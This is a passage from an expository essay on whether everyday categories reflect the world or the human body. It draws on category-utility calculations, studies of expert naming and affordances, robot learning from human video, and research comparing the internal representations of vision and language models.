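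Rosch and colleagues suggested that basic categories have the highest *cue validity*, which measures how reliably features indicate a category. But Murphy pointed out in 1982 that if cue validity is an ordinary probability, the broadest category always scores highest, because anything with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The reverse measure, how reliably a category indicates its features, tends to favour the narrowest category, because robins are more alike than birds in general are.

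Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, combine the two considerations in a measure called *category utility*, which they had introduced in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (1985). It measures how much better someone can guess a thing's features after learning that it belongs to a category:

P(c) × [Σ P(f|c)² − Σ P(f)²]

P(c) is the proportion of all things that belong to category *c*. P(f) is the proportion of all things that have feature *f*, and P(f|c) is the proportion of the category's members that have it. Σ means we add up the results for all the features.

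The squares come from assuming that people guess a feature as often as it occurs. Suppose 60 per cent of newspapers have a picture on the front, and someone who knows this guesses "picture" 60 per cent of the time. They will correctly guess "picture" for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of newspapers. If 90 per cent of tabloids have a picture, the figure for tabloids is 81 per cent. The difference, 0.45, is what the person gains by learning that a paper is a tabloid. Black ink adds nothing, because every newspaper has it. Multiplying by P(c) makes rare categories less valuable, since a person seldom gets to use them.

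An invented example shows how a middle level can score highest. Suppose a learner meets eight equally common kinds of object. They form four middle groups of two kinds each, and two broad groups of four kinds each. Each broad group has one feature that all its members share and nothing else has. Each middle group has three such features, and each kind has one. The learner gets credit for correctly guessing that a feature is present, but not for correctly guessing that one is absent.

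To find the utility of a middle group, first work out how well the learner can guess without knowing any categories. Half of all objects have each of the two broad features, a quarter have each of the twelve middle features, and an eighth have each of the eight narrow ones. The sum of the squares is

2 × (1/2)² + 12 × (1/4)² + 8 × (1/8)² = 1.375

If the learner knows which middle group an object belongs to, it can be certain of one broad feature and three middle ones, and the object has an even chance of having each of two narrow features. The sum is 4 + 2 × (1/2)², or 4.5. A quarter of all objects belong to the group, so its utility is (4.5 − 1.375)/4, or about 0.78. The first row of the table gives the results for all three levels.

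| | Broad group | Middle group | Single kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that senses every feature | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Learner that senses one of each middle group's three features | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The second learner encounters the same objects, but its sensors can't detect two of the three features that distinguish each middle group, so it does best with the broad groups. It could still tell the middle groups apart by the remaining feature. The two learners could therefore agree on every boundary but would use different levels by default, as one person might say "furniture" where another says "chair".

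Corter and Gluck tested their formula on attribute lists for furniture, fruit and musical instruments from Rosch's study. In all three hierarchies, the basic level had the highest utility. For furniture, basic-level utility averaged 1.54, compared with 0.84 at the subordinate level. But the superordinate level couldn't have scored highest, because Corter and Gluck treated the whole superordinate category as the population, so every item was already known to be furniture, for example, and learning that it was furniture didn't help.

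They therefore added an imaginary second category of the same size that shared no features with the first. Only five of the nine basic categories then beat their superordinate. "Chair" still beat "furniture", but "fruit" now beat "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When the researchers let the imaginary category share two of fruit's features, "apple" and "peach" beat "fruit" again. So the best level depends on the other things the learner has to deal with, as well as on the objects and the learner's senses.

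Other experiments show that a middle level can be easiest to use even when people have no familiar words for it. In 1982 Murphy and Smith taught people names for 16 drawings of imaginary tools at three levels of generality. They designed the drawings so that the middle level should be basic, and people were indeed quickest to confirm that a drawing matched its middle-level name. This is good evidence that the arrangement of features can produce the preference without culture, but it doesn't show that features would be arranged the same way for a machine.

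### When people use a different level

The preferred level also varies among people. Rosch and colleagues expected students to treat maple, trout and sparrow as basic categories, because Berlin's work on plant names suggested that the natural groups were at that level. Instead, the students treated tree, fish and bird as basic. The judges accepted 14 attributes for birds in general and an average of only 16 for cardinals, eagles and sparrows.

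One possible reason is that genera such as oak and maple are not very distinct. Across North America, some oaks resemble some maples in their shape, leaves or seeds. Berlin replied that villagers meet only the few species that grow near them, and that genera can be easier to tell apart among those few. Rosch and colleagues thought it more likely that both levels could be basic and that their city-dwelling students didn't know enough to use the lower one. They also noted that English has many single-word names at the lower level, such as "oak" and "trout", which suggests that earlier English speakers found it basic.

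The best level for naming a tree may still differ from the best level for reasoning about it, since the Americans in Atran's experiments reasoned mainly at the level of "oak".

One participant in Rosch's study had been an aeroplane mechanic. Most students listed few attributes of aeroplanes, but the mechanic listed many and described different movements for working on different engines. He pictured planes from below, with their engines in view, while others pictured them from the top or side.

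Tanaka and Taylor studied such differences systematically with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, each with at least ten years' experience. When the experts listed features in their own field, they added almost as many at the level of "robin" or "beagle" as at the basic level of "bird" or "dog". Outside their field, they added many more at the basic level than at the more specific one, as Rosch's students had done. The researchers also asked the experts to name pictures as quickly as possible, and the table gives the percentage of pictures that received each type of name.

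| | Subordinate name, such as "robin" | Basic name, such as "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird experts naming birds | 74 | 26 |
| Dog experts naming dogs | 40 | 60 |
| Both groups naming animals outside their field | 21 | 76 |

In a third test, experts shown pictures from their own field confirmed the subordinate name as quickly as the basic name. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, propose that expertise in recognising things generally shifts people towards a more specific level.

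The difference between the two kinds of expert suggests that this depends on how people use their knowledge. Birdwatchers spend much of their time identifying species. Dog experts tend to train, groom or breed just one or two kinds of dog, and only one dog expert in the study had worked directly with the breeds in the naming test. The dog experts knew a good deal about other breeds but had less practice naming them.

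Category utility doesn't explain the birdwatchers' choice very well. Suppose an expert in the invented example learns three distinctive features for each kind, as many as each middle group has. The utility of a single kind rises to 0.67, but that of a middle group rises to 0.97 because its members are twice as common. A single kind has the higher utility only if it has more than 22 features of its own. By this measure, someone who knew as much about robins as about birds should still say "bird".

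The formula does better with a different population of things to name. On a birdwatching trip, nearly everything of interest is a bird, so calling something a bird is almost useless. But Tanaka and Taylor's naming test mixed birds with tools, food, furniture and other things, so "bird" would have been informative. Perhaps the experts were following a habit from the field.

Rosch and colleagues saw that narrowing the range of objects a learner deals with could make the basic level more specific without limit. Screwdrivers of one exact type and length could be a basic category if the learner dealt only with very short screwdrivers of that type. They thought this described human expertise poorly but might suit "a specialized machine". If so, a machine that inspects screws all day could have a basic level that no human language has words for, even if its camera worked exactly like a human eye.

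### Do AI models prefer the basic level?

*Vision-language models* are AI models that take in images and text. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested two of them, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, on 28,250 photographs from 565 categories. The researchers asked each model to describe the main subject "in minimal words" and checked whether the answer contained the basic-level name. Llama used that name for 60 per cent of the images and Molmo for 52 per cent.

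Both models used basic names slightly more often for living things than for other objects. They used basic names less often, 54 and 49 per cent of the time, when the researchers told them to answer as an expert on the subject. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models learned human habits of categorisation from human data.

The evidence for a human-like preference is rather weak. The test counted every other answer as a failure to use the basic level, though some could have been synonyms or mistakes. The researchers didn't ask people to describe the same images, and 52 per cent is far below the near-total agreement of Rosch's students. The experts' result may also be due to the limit of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), because each answer had to begin with the kind of expert the model was, which left fewer tokens for naming the object.

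Other models may give broad names even when they could give narrower ones. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, asked Qwen2.5VL-7B to identify objects without a list of options. For pictures of particular cars and aircraft, almost three-quarters of its answers were correct but much too general. When the researchers had it answer 64 times per image and kept the best answer, the results were much more specific, which suggests that the model had often learned narrower names than it first gave. This method somewhat overstates what the model had learned, because the researchers used the correct label to choose the best answer and could have picked a lucky guess.

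Angheben and colleagues suspect that the model tends to use broad names because they are more common in its training data. Word frequency doesn't explain why people prefer the basic level. In nine of the 15 comparisons that Rosch and colleagues could make, the superordinate word was more common than the basic one, yet people still used the basic one. But frequency could easily explain why a model uses broad names. If people usually write "dog" under photographs of labradors, a model trained on those captions will tend to output "dog" even if nothing else about the images favours that level.

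It is also easy to change how specific a model's names for things are. Angheben and colleagues trained the same model on pictures of birds, rewarding it for the most specific correct answers it could give. It then gave more specific names for other things too, without making more mistakes. The name a model prefers can therefore depend more on what its trainers rewarded than on how the model divides up the world.

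None of these experiments directly tests whether the models' preference came from human captions. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on the same images, but replacing the basic-level words in the captions with broader or narrower ones. If each model then preferred the level used in its own captions, the preference would have come from the words.

But images contain some of the hierarchy even without captions. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which learns to match images with text. They checked whether categories resemble their own subcategories more than unrelated categories, as when "dog" is closer to "labrador" than to "cat". When they compared only the raw pixels of photographs, an average of 27 per cent of the unrelated categories broke this rule, compared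 with 51 per cent after they shuffled the hierarchy. In trained CLIP, the figure for images fell to 3 per cent.

CLIP's representations of the words, by contrast, showed little of the hierarchy before training and acquired it only as the system learned which captions went with which images. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a photograph of a labrador can be captioned "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the word "dog" comes to represent the average of many kinds of dog. Their result concerns how categories nest and doesn't show which level a learner would prefer. People had also chosen both the photographs and the hierarchy.

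Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan (2026), in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation*, looked for a preferred level in two learners that received small grey images of handwritten digits and clothing, without any names. One was Cobweb, a 1987 program that sorts examples into a tree of categories by maximising a version of category utility. The other was a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from images. With a little noise, the model can still distinguish individual images, but as the noise increases, similar images merge into broader and broader types.

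Wang and colleagues measured how distinctive the categories were at each level of generality, meaning how much better a category predicts its own members than a description of the whole collection does. For both learners, categories were most distinctive at a middle level on both sets of images. The diffusion model is the more interesting case because nobody had designed it to form useful categories. Its result suggests that a learner can have something like a basic level without being given human names for things.

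But the level wasn't clearly the one people use. Wang and colleagues say the categories at the peak match those people treat as basic, and their examples do look like ordinary digits and clothes. However, the clothing had only ten labels, while Cobweb had 64 categories at that level and the diffusion model had 108. For the ten digits, they had 93 and 150. Both learners seem to have done best with categories several times narrower than "shoe" or "seven", perhaps because two ways of writing a seven can have quite different pixels.

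## Which categories depend on what a human body can do?

Rosch's students described similar movements for chairs partly because they all bend their knees to sit. Similar bodies could therefore make people agree about categories that a differently built mind would have no use for.

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word *affordances* for what an environment offers a particular animal, for good or ill. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he explains that ground affords support if it is nearly level, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a cow. A firm, level surface also affords sitting if it is knee-high, but a surface that is knee-high for an adult is too high for a small child.

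An affordance is therefore a relation between an object and a body. A ten-inch cube is the same size for everyone, but it is too big for a human hand to grasp and might not be for a larger one. Affordances still aren't a matter of opinion. Gibson points out that a postbox affords posting letters even when someone has no letter to post. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, report that his successors disagree about whether affordances belong to the environment and are matched by abilities in the animal, or belong to the environment and animal together. On either account, working out what an object affords requires knowing something about the body that will use it.

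### Which steps can a person climb?

In 1984 the psychologist William Warren asked a group of short people and a group of tall people to judge whether they could climb steps of various heights. Lobo and colleagues describe how the height that people judged climbable half the time was greater for the tall group, but was about 0.88 of leg length in both groups.

Warren also proposed a formula for the highest step a body can manage:

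R = L + U − S

Here *L* is the length of the whole leg, *U* the length of the upper leg and *S* the length of the lower leg. The formula follows from picturing a person who stands on one leg and lifts the other knee as high as the joints could possibly allow. The hip is at height *L*, the raised knee is *U* above the hip, and the foot hangs *S* below the knee. The table applies the formula to two imaginary bodies with the same proportions.

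| | Whole leg | Upper leg | Lower leg | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger body | 0.80 m | 0.35 m | 0.45 m | 0.70 m |
| Smaller body | 0.40 m | 0.175 m | 0.225 m | 0.35 m |

Only the one with the larger body can climb a step of 0.5 metres. The two could agree exactly on the step's height and apply the same rule, yet put it in different categories. In the earlier equation for how the world and the learner combine, the term *dWL* represents this effect, since it depends on both at once. A robot on wheels has no leg length to put into the formula, so it would need a different rule.

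Leg length isn't always enough to predict people's judgements. In another experiment, height made no difference to how men and boys judged projected pictures of steps. Unlike young adults, older adults don't seem to choose their highest step by its ratio to hip height.

*Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes an experiment in which large and small adults walked through openings of different widths. Both groups began to turn their shoulders when the opening was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. When they only judged whether they could walk straight through, the limit was 1.16 times their shoulder width. Bumblebees also turn, flying sideways when a gap is less than about twice their wingspan, and larger bees start to do so at wider gaps.

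People and bees seem to gauge the gap differently. People on the ground can compare it with their eye height. Warren and a colleague secretly raised the floor beyond a viewing screen, which made gaps span more of a person's apparent eye height. People then judged narrower gaps to be passable. A flying bee can't use this method. It hovers and swings from side to side, apparently measuring the gap by how its edges seem to move.

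A bee is built very differently from a person and has learned nothing from people, so this supports the world explanation. Anything that moves among solid objects has to distinguish the gaps it fits through from those it doesn't. Bees and people both make this distinction, but they draw the line at different widths. An adult with shoulders 45 centimetres wide turns sideways at any opening under about 59 centimetres, while a bee with a wingspan of 2.5 centimetres flies straight through anything over 5 centimetres.

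Even for one person, the line between passable and impassable openings isn't sharp. In *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, Franchak and Adolph (2014) fitted curves to how often people got through openings without turning. A narrow-shouldered woman and a broad-shouldered man each had a small range of widths at which they sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. She succeeded half the time at 46.6 centimetres and he did at 55.2, so a 50-centimetre opening would almost certainly be passable for her and impassable for him.

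Skill matters as well as size. In data on 178 infants, Franchak and Adolph found that walking experience was a better predictor than age of the steepest slope an infant could manage. Lobo and colleagues describe related work in which infants who had learned to judge slopes as crawlers had to learn again when they began to walk. These infants had the same eyes, parents and home as before, but they moved in a new way, and their old distinction between safe and unsafe slopes no longer worked.

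### Does "chair" depend on sitting?

The linguist George Lakoff argued that everyday categories in general rest on relations of this sort. In *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), Lakoff started from the shapes, movements and mental pictures that distinguish the basic level. These depend on both the objects and how people perceive, imagine and handle them, so Lakoff called them *interactional properties*. If the most natural human categories are built from such properties, creatures with other bodies should find other categories natural. This is a shared-learner explanation, though Lakoff accepted that a real world exists and limits which categories work.

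Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson had earlier used the example of a fake gun. It looks like a gun, fits the hand like one and can be used to threaten someone, but it doesn't shoot. People understand the phrase "fake gun" at once, which suggests that their concept of a gun includes how people hold and use it as well as how it works.

Lakoff's term "interactional" covers perceiving an object as well as handling it, so it applies to almost anything people can notice about the object. With a term that broad, the argument can't predict which categories a machine should lack. Limiting the term to bodily action gives clearer predictions. Those predictions fit wild birds poorly, since American students with no practical experience of Peruvian tanagers sorted them much as the Aguaruna did. The predictions should fit better for things that people use.

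Affordances also don't divide objects into separate classes. Gibson's example is a stone, which can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer. If categories followed affordances alone, the stone would belong to all four categories, so something else must explain why people usually call it a stone.

How much a learner would miss without a human body varies from one category to another:

- **Chair.** A learner with no legs could notice that many chairs have a back, a flat surface and four supports. It would be more likely to miss the wider category of seats, which for Gibson includes a rock ledge as well as a couch. What these have in common is a firm, level surface at the height of a human knee.

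- **Handle.** A door knob, the ear of a mug and a suitcase strap have very different shapes. They belong together because a hand can close around each of them. A robot that lifts things with a suction cup would have no use for the strap, and the best "handle" on a cardboard box would be the middle of its smooth lid. A gripper with two jaws would favour the mug's ear, or its rim, which nobody calls a handle.

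- **Food.** Bread, oysters and honey neither look nor feel alike. A learner with no stomach would have to know what human digestion does with them to see why they belong together. Some of the category would survive a change of body, since many animals can live on sugar, fat and protein. Its edges would not, because grass feeds a cow and chocolate can kill a dog.

- **Container.** This depends on the body least. A bucket keeps water in one place whether or not anyone has hands to carry it, so a learner that had to predict where the water would be should find the category useful. What a container holds depends on its contents too, as a sieve holds potatoes but not water. A learner with no hands or mouth would mainly miss the finer divisions, such as the one between a cup and a bowl.

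So Lakoff's argument is convincing for handles and seats, but much less so for containers. To find out whether a machine would share a human category, one could start by asking how similar the category's members are apart from how people use them.

### People build the world to fit themselves

The best reply to Lakoff is that people are part of the world too, and they have rebuilt much of it. Gibson describes how humans have levelled, paved and built on the land to change what they can do there. Stairs, for example, replace steep slopes with steps that suit human legs. A machine in a town therefore encounters human bodies indirectly, through the shapes of things people have made.

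On a rocky hillside, flat ledges occur at every height, and nothing distinguishes the ones at a good height for sitting. But in a furnished house, many flat surfaces are about 45 centimetres from the floor, many are about 75 and few are in between, because furniture makers know how people sit and eat. The lower surfaces also tend to have backs and to stand beside the higher ones. A learner with a camera and no body could find "chair" and "table" from these correlations alone, much as other learners found groups of animals from correlated features.

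This reply refutes the claim that a machine needs legs to have the category "chair", but it supports the world explanation less than it seems to. The gap between 45 and 75 centimetres is real, but it exists because of human bodies. In the causal graph described earlier, an arrow now runs from the learner to the world, so the machine's agreement with people no longer distinguishes well between the two explanations. A machine in a furnished house, like one that has learned from human writing, would be quite likely to agree with people even about a category that comes only from the human body.

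The agreement also depends on how people have furnished a place. Gibson notes that people in some cultures habitually sit rather than squat or kneel. A machine that learned only from homes without chairs would find no cluster of surfaces at knee height.

### Predicting with a category and acting on it

A learner can use a category for *prediction*, to expect what will happen, or for *action*, to decide what to do with its own body. A robot vacuum cleaner with a good camera might predict that a tired visitor will go to the chair. But when it cleans the floor, it treats the chair as four thin obstacles with a passage between them, and it might put a low table in the same category.

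People also have both kinds of category. Gibson says that children have to learn what things afford other people as well as themselves, and any parent can see that a stair is too high for a toddler. A machine without legs might do this using Warren's ratio. If it knew the length of someone's legs, it could multiply that by 0.88 to predict which steps the person would call climbable.

How well a machine can extend such a category to new cases depends on what it has learned. A machine that had learned only how chairs look would have no reason to expect a hiker to sit on a tree stump, unlike one that had learned about knees and firm surfaces. A machine could therefore agree with people about every object in a furniture shop without having learned how an object must suit a human body to be a seat.

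### Can robots learn from human hands?

Robotics offers a more direct test, because engineers can train one system on recordings of different bodies. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The team, from the company Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech, recorded 14 hours of people doing household tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked their hands, and the researchers put each hand's path in the same format as the path of a robot's gripper. They then trained the model on equal parts human and robot data, treating the human as one more robot.

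Each test required something shown only in the human recordings. The table's first two rows give success rates, and the others give scores for putting things in the right place, all in per cent.

| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data only | Human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53 | 63 |
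| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57 | 78 |

The benefit of the human recordings depended on what the model had learned beforehand. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models that had first trained on different fractions of the scenes and tasks in the company's robot data. The recordings didn't help models that had trained on none or a quarter of those scenes and tasks, but they helped a good deal when models had trained on three-quarters or all of them. They helped more when the earlier training also included many other kinds of robot.

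The model's internal representations changed in a similar way. Without earlier robot training, its representations of human and robot data formed separate clusters, but these overlapped more as the training became more varied. Kareer and colleagues conclude that varied training produces representations that don't depend on the body.

Shared representations may not require training on many bodies. The human recordings already helped when the earlier robot data came only from the two types of robot used in the tests. Much of the effect seems to have come from varied scenes and tasks, and further bodies added to it. The overlap also comes from a plot that reduces many dimensions to two, so it is only a rough guide to what the model treats as alike. Kareer and colleagues also mention earlier work with less data in which human recordings improved performance although the representations stayed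 separate, so success at a task doesn't prove that a robot shares human categories.

Newer work supports the same conclusion, though some of the results are weak. *EWAM* (2026) compares two versions of a robot controller that differed only in whether their first training used human or robot data. Both then trained on the same 60 robot and 30 human recordings of pouring. The version that started with human data succeeded in six of its ten attempts and the other in four of ten, which is too few attempts to be strong evidence. Starting with human data also helped at every stage tested across 50 tasks on another type of robot, which is better evidence.

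Other researchers design similarities into the training. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) trains models with descriptions that suit many robots, such as movements put into words, the gripper's path and boxes drawn around objects. If robots trained this way represent a task alike, that is partly because engineers chose what they should have in common. Kareer and colleagues also did some of this when they described hands and grippers in the same terms.

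None of these robots learned about human activity from scratch. The model that Kareer and colleagues used was built on one trained on images and text made by people, and human operators had guided the robots in its training data. The rooms, cartons and jewellery boxes were also made for human hands. The results show that a machine with a different body can learn from what people do, but not that it would have arrived at the same categories on its own.

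The robots also learned little from people beyond where things go and how to move towards them. Kareer and colleagues found it hard to tell from video how far a person's hand was open, so the model learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. A category like "handle" depends most on this opening and closing, and the experiment didn't test whether that would carry over from a hand to a gripper.

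## Are AI systems trained on human data independent witnesses?

The model behind those robots had already learned from pictures and sentences made by people before it saw a recording of a human hand. Most AI systems start with similar material, so a machine with no eyes, hands or stomach can still learn patterns that come from having them.

Human eyesight, posture, interests and naming habits all affect what a machine learns from a photograph of a dog. The camera records red, green and blue light because human eyes have three types of cone. Someone decides that the dog is worth a picture, holds the camera at roughly head height and puts the dog in the middle of the frame. Someone else labels the picture "dog", the basic-level name, instead of "mammal" or "labrador". Text is also shaped by human interests, because people mostly write about things they noticed and cared about.

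In the causal graph described earlier, training on human records adds an arrow from human biology to the machine's categories. The machine's categories and people's categories then have a common cause besides the world, just as the categories of two cultures do. This is why the earlier Bayesian example gave so little weight to agreement from a machine that had learned from human writing.

AI systems can learn human judgments most directly from people's ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) used ratings of how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each of six senses and with each of five parts of the body. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini on the ratings for 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The training raised the correlation between the model's pattern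 of similarities between words and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English figure to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's match with people on bodily actions also improved.

The model still could not smell or touch anything. Someone who saw only the finished version might take its agreement with people about smell as evidence that our ideas about smell come from the world.

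### How do researchers compare two models?

A neural network represents each item, such as a picture or a sentence, as a long list of numbers. Two networks' lists may differ in length and in what each number means, so researchers usually compare which items each network represents as similar. The *representational alignment* of two learners is the degree to which they represent the same pairs of items as similar.

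One measure of it, *mutual nearest neighbours*, is the share of each item's *k* closest items that two models have in common. In this invented example, *k* is 2, the image model receives pictures, and the text model receives their captions.

| Item | Closest two for the image model | Closest two for the text model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Swan, sheep | Brown bear, seal | 0 |
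| Robin | Wren, sparrow | Sparrow, blackbird | 0.5 |
| Tractor | Digger, lorry | Lorry, digger | 1 |

The average for these three items is 0.5. Unrelated models would average *k*/(*n* − 1) in a collection of *n* items, or about 0.02 for 100 items.

*Centred kernel alignment* uses all the similarities at once. For each model, a researcher makes a table of how similar every item is to every other, then adjusts it so that each row and column averages zero. If the adjusted tables are *K* and *L*, the score is

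Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over every entry. The score is 1 if the tables are identical apart from their scale. Large entries count most, so it depends mainly on broad differences, such as that between animals and vehicles, and much less on whether a robin is closer to a wren or a sparrow.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text are like shadows, or *projections*, of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should end up representing that world. This resembles Wentworth's convergence claim,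 but it concerns measurable similarities inside trained networks.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

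"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks might come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which leaves fewer representations they are likely to learn.

They also prove a result about an idealised learner that judges which things occur together. It ends up giving two things, *a* and *b*, a similarity (apart from a constant) of

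log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose it is raining at 10 per cent of moments, an umbrella is open at 5 per cent, and both are true at 4 per cent. If rain and umbrellas were unrelated, they would coincide at 0.5 per cent of moments, so they coincide eight times as often as they would by chance. The similarity is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. If every moment has exactly one picture and one sentence, the same frequencies hold in both, and a learner trained on either the pictures or the sentences will arrive at 2.1.

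Real pictures and sentences don't match up like this. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words can't fully convey a solar eclipse and that a picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech. They found that more detailed captions improved alignment, as one would expect if short captions leave out part of what the picture shows. They also say that researchers' preference for human-like systems may be producing some of the convergence.

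### Does the agreement survive closer tests?

Larger models can get higher alignment scores without agreeing more. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. Larger models tend to represent each item with more numbers, which raises some alignment scores even for unrelated models. They also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 12 layers and the other has 32, that makes 384 comparisons, each of which could produce a high score by chance.

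To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find the score that chance would rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real scores so that this score became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. If chance rarely exceeded 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.3 would become (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

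Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, centred kernel alignment scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose steadily with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks are converging only on shared local neighbourhoods.

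But in a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be just another vehicle, so two models can choose the same neighbour because there is no better match. In a larger collection, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by looking for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. The table gives the mutual-nearest-neighbour scores for one vision model and one language model.

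| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Closest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Closest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The score for the closest ten is still far above chance, but the two models now share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding items doesn't always destroy agreement. The score for vision and language also held steady when the neighbourhood was always the closest 1 per cent of the collection.

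In the Aristotelian result, the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues called local were fairly broad, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent of the collection. The models seem to group cars with other cars, but mostly differ in which car they place closest to a given one.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. The new models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were not more aligned with vision, although the earlier trend predicted they would be. The trend partly continued when models were judged by two measures closer to predicting text.

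To check whether the captions had left out too much, the team had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Longer captions improved alignment only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words. When the researchers then ranked all the pairs of items by similarity and compared the rankings, vision and language models agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as well as vision models agreed with one another. On centred kernel alignment, a measure that gives more weight to broad differences, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent.

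Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse meaning but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. When they ranked only pairs of photographs from the same class, such as two pictures of one kind of dog, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent, well above that for the whole collection. So the models agree on some fine distinctions, and some of the mismatch may lie in how similarities within a class compare with those between classes.

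How much two models share therefore depends partly on the measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes this its main point and proposes that researchers list all the alignment criteria two models meet, instead of asking whether they are aligned. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even very similar internal structures wouldn't show that models represent reality. For instance, two models might both recognise sheep partly by the grass around them, so their agreement would reflect how sheep are usually photographed as well as what sheep are like.

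### What do language models know about smell and movement?

If human records could fully substitute for a body, language models should match people as well on smell as on emotion. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Each model rated the words on 18 scales. Seven covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hand or the foot.

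People don't agree perfectly either, so the researchers also measured how closely one person's ratings matched another's. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that a model matched individual people less closely than people matched each other.

| | General (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Actions (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
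| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human standard on any scale for senses or actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe actions less often than sensations, or that knowledge of actions depends more on having a body. Either way, text seems to reflect some effects of human biology much better than others.

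Training on images may have helped. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales closely related to vision, and Gemini's advantage over PaLM showed the same pattern less clearly. But the models in each pair also differed in other ways, many of them secret, and Gemini still fell short on every scale for senses and actions. More surprisingly, GPT-4 matched individual people better than they matched one another on the scale for hand and arm actions, although it has no hands. Images might explain some of that, but the human ratings had also been published, so they could have been in GPT-4's training data.

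Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language. If it is deeply embedded, even a text-only model has learned from other people's senses, as a person born blind does, so its agreement with people is weak evidence about the world.

Each rating covers only one feature. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead tests which of three objects models choose as the odd one out, and compares the results with 4.7 million choices that people had made. The objects came from a list of 1,854 everyday things. ChatGPT-3.5 received names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. From each set of choices, the researchers calculated the 66 dimensions that best explained them, such as how closely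 an object is related to animals or food.

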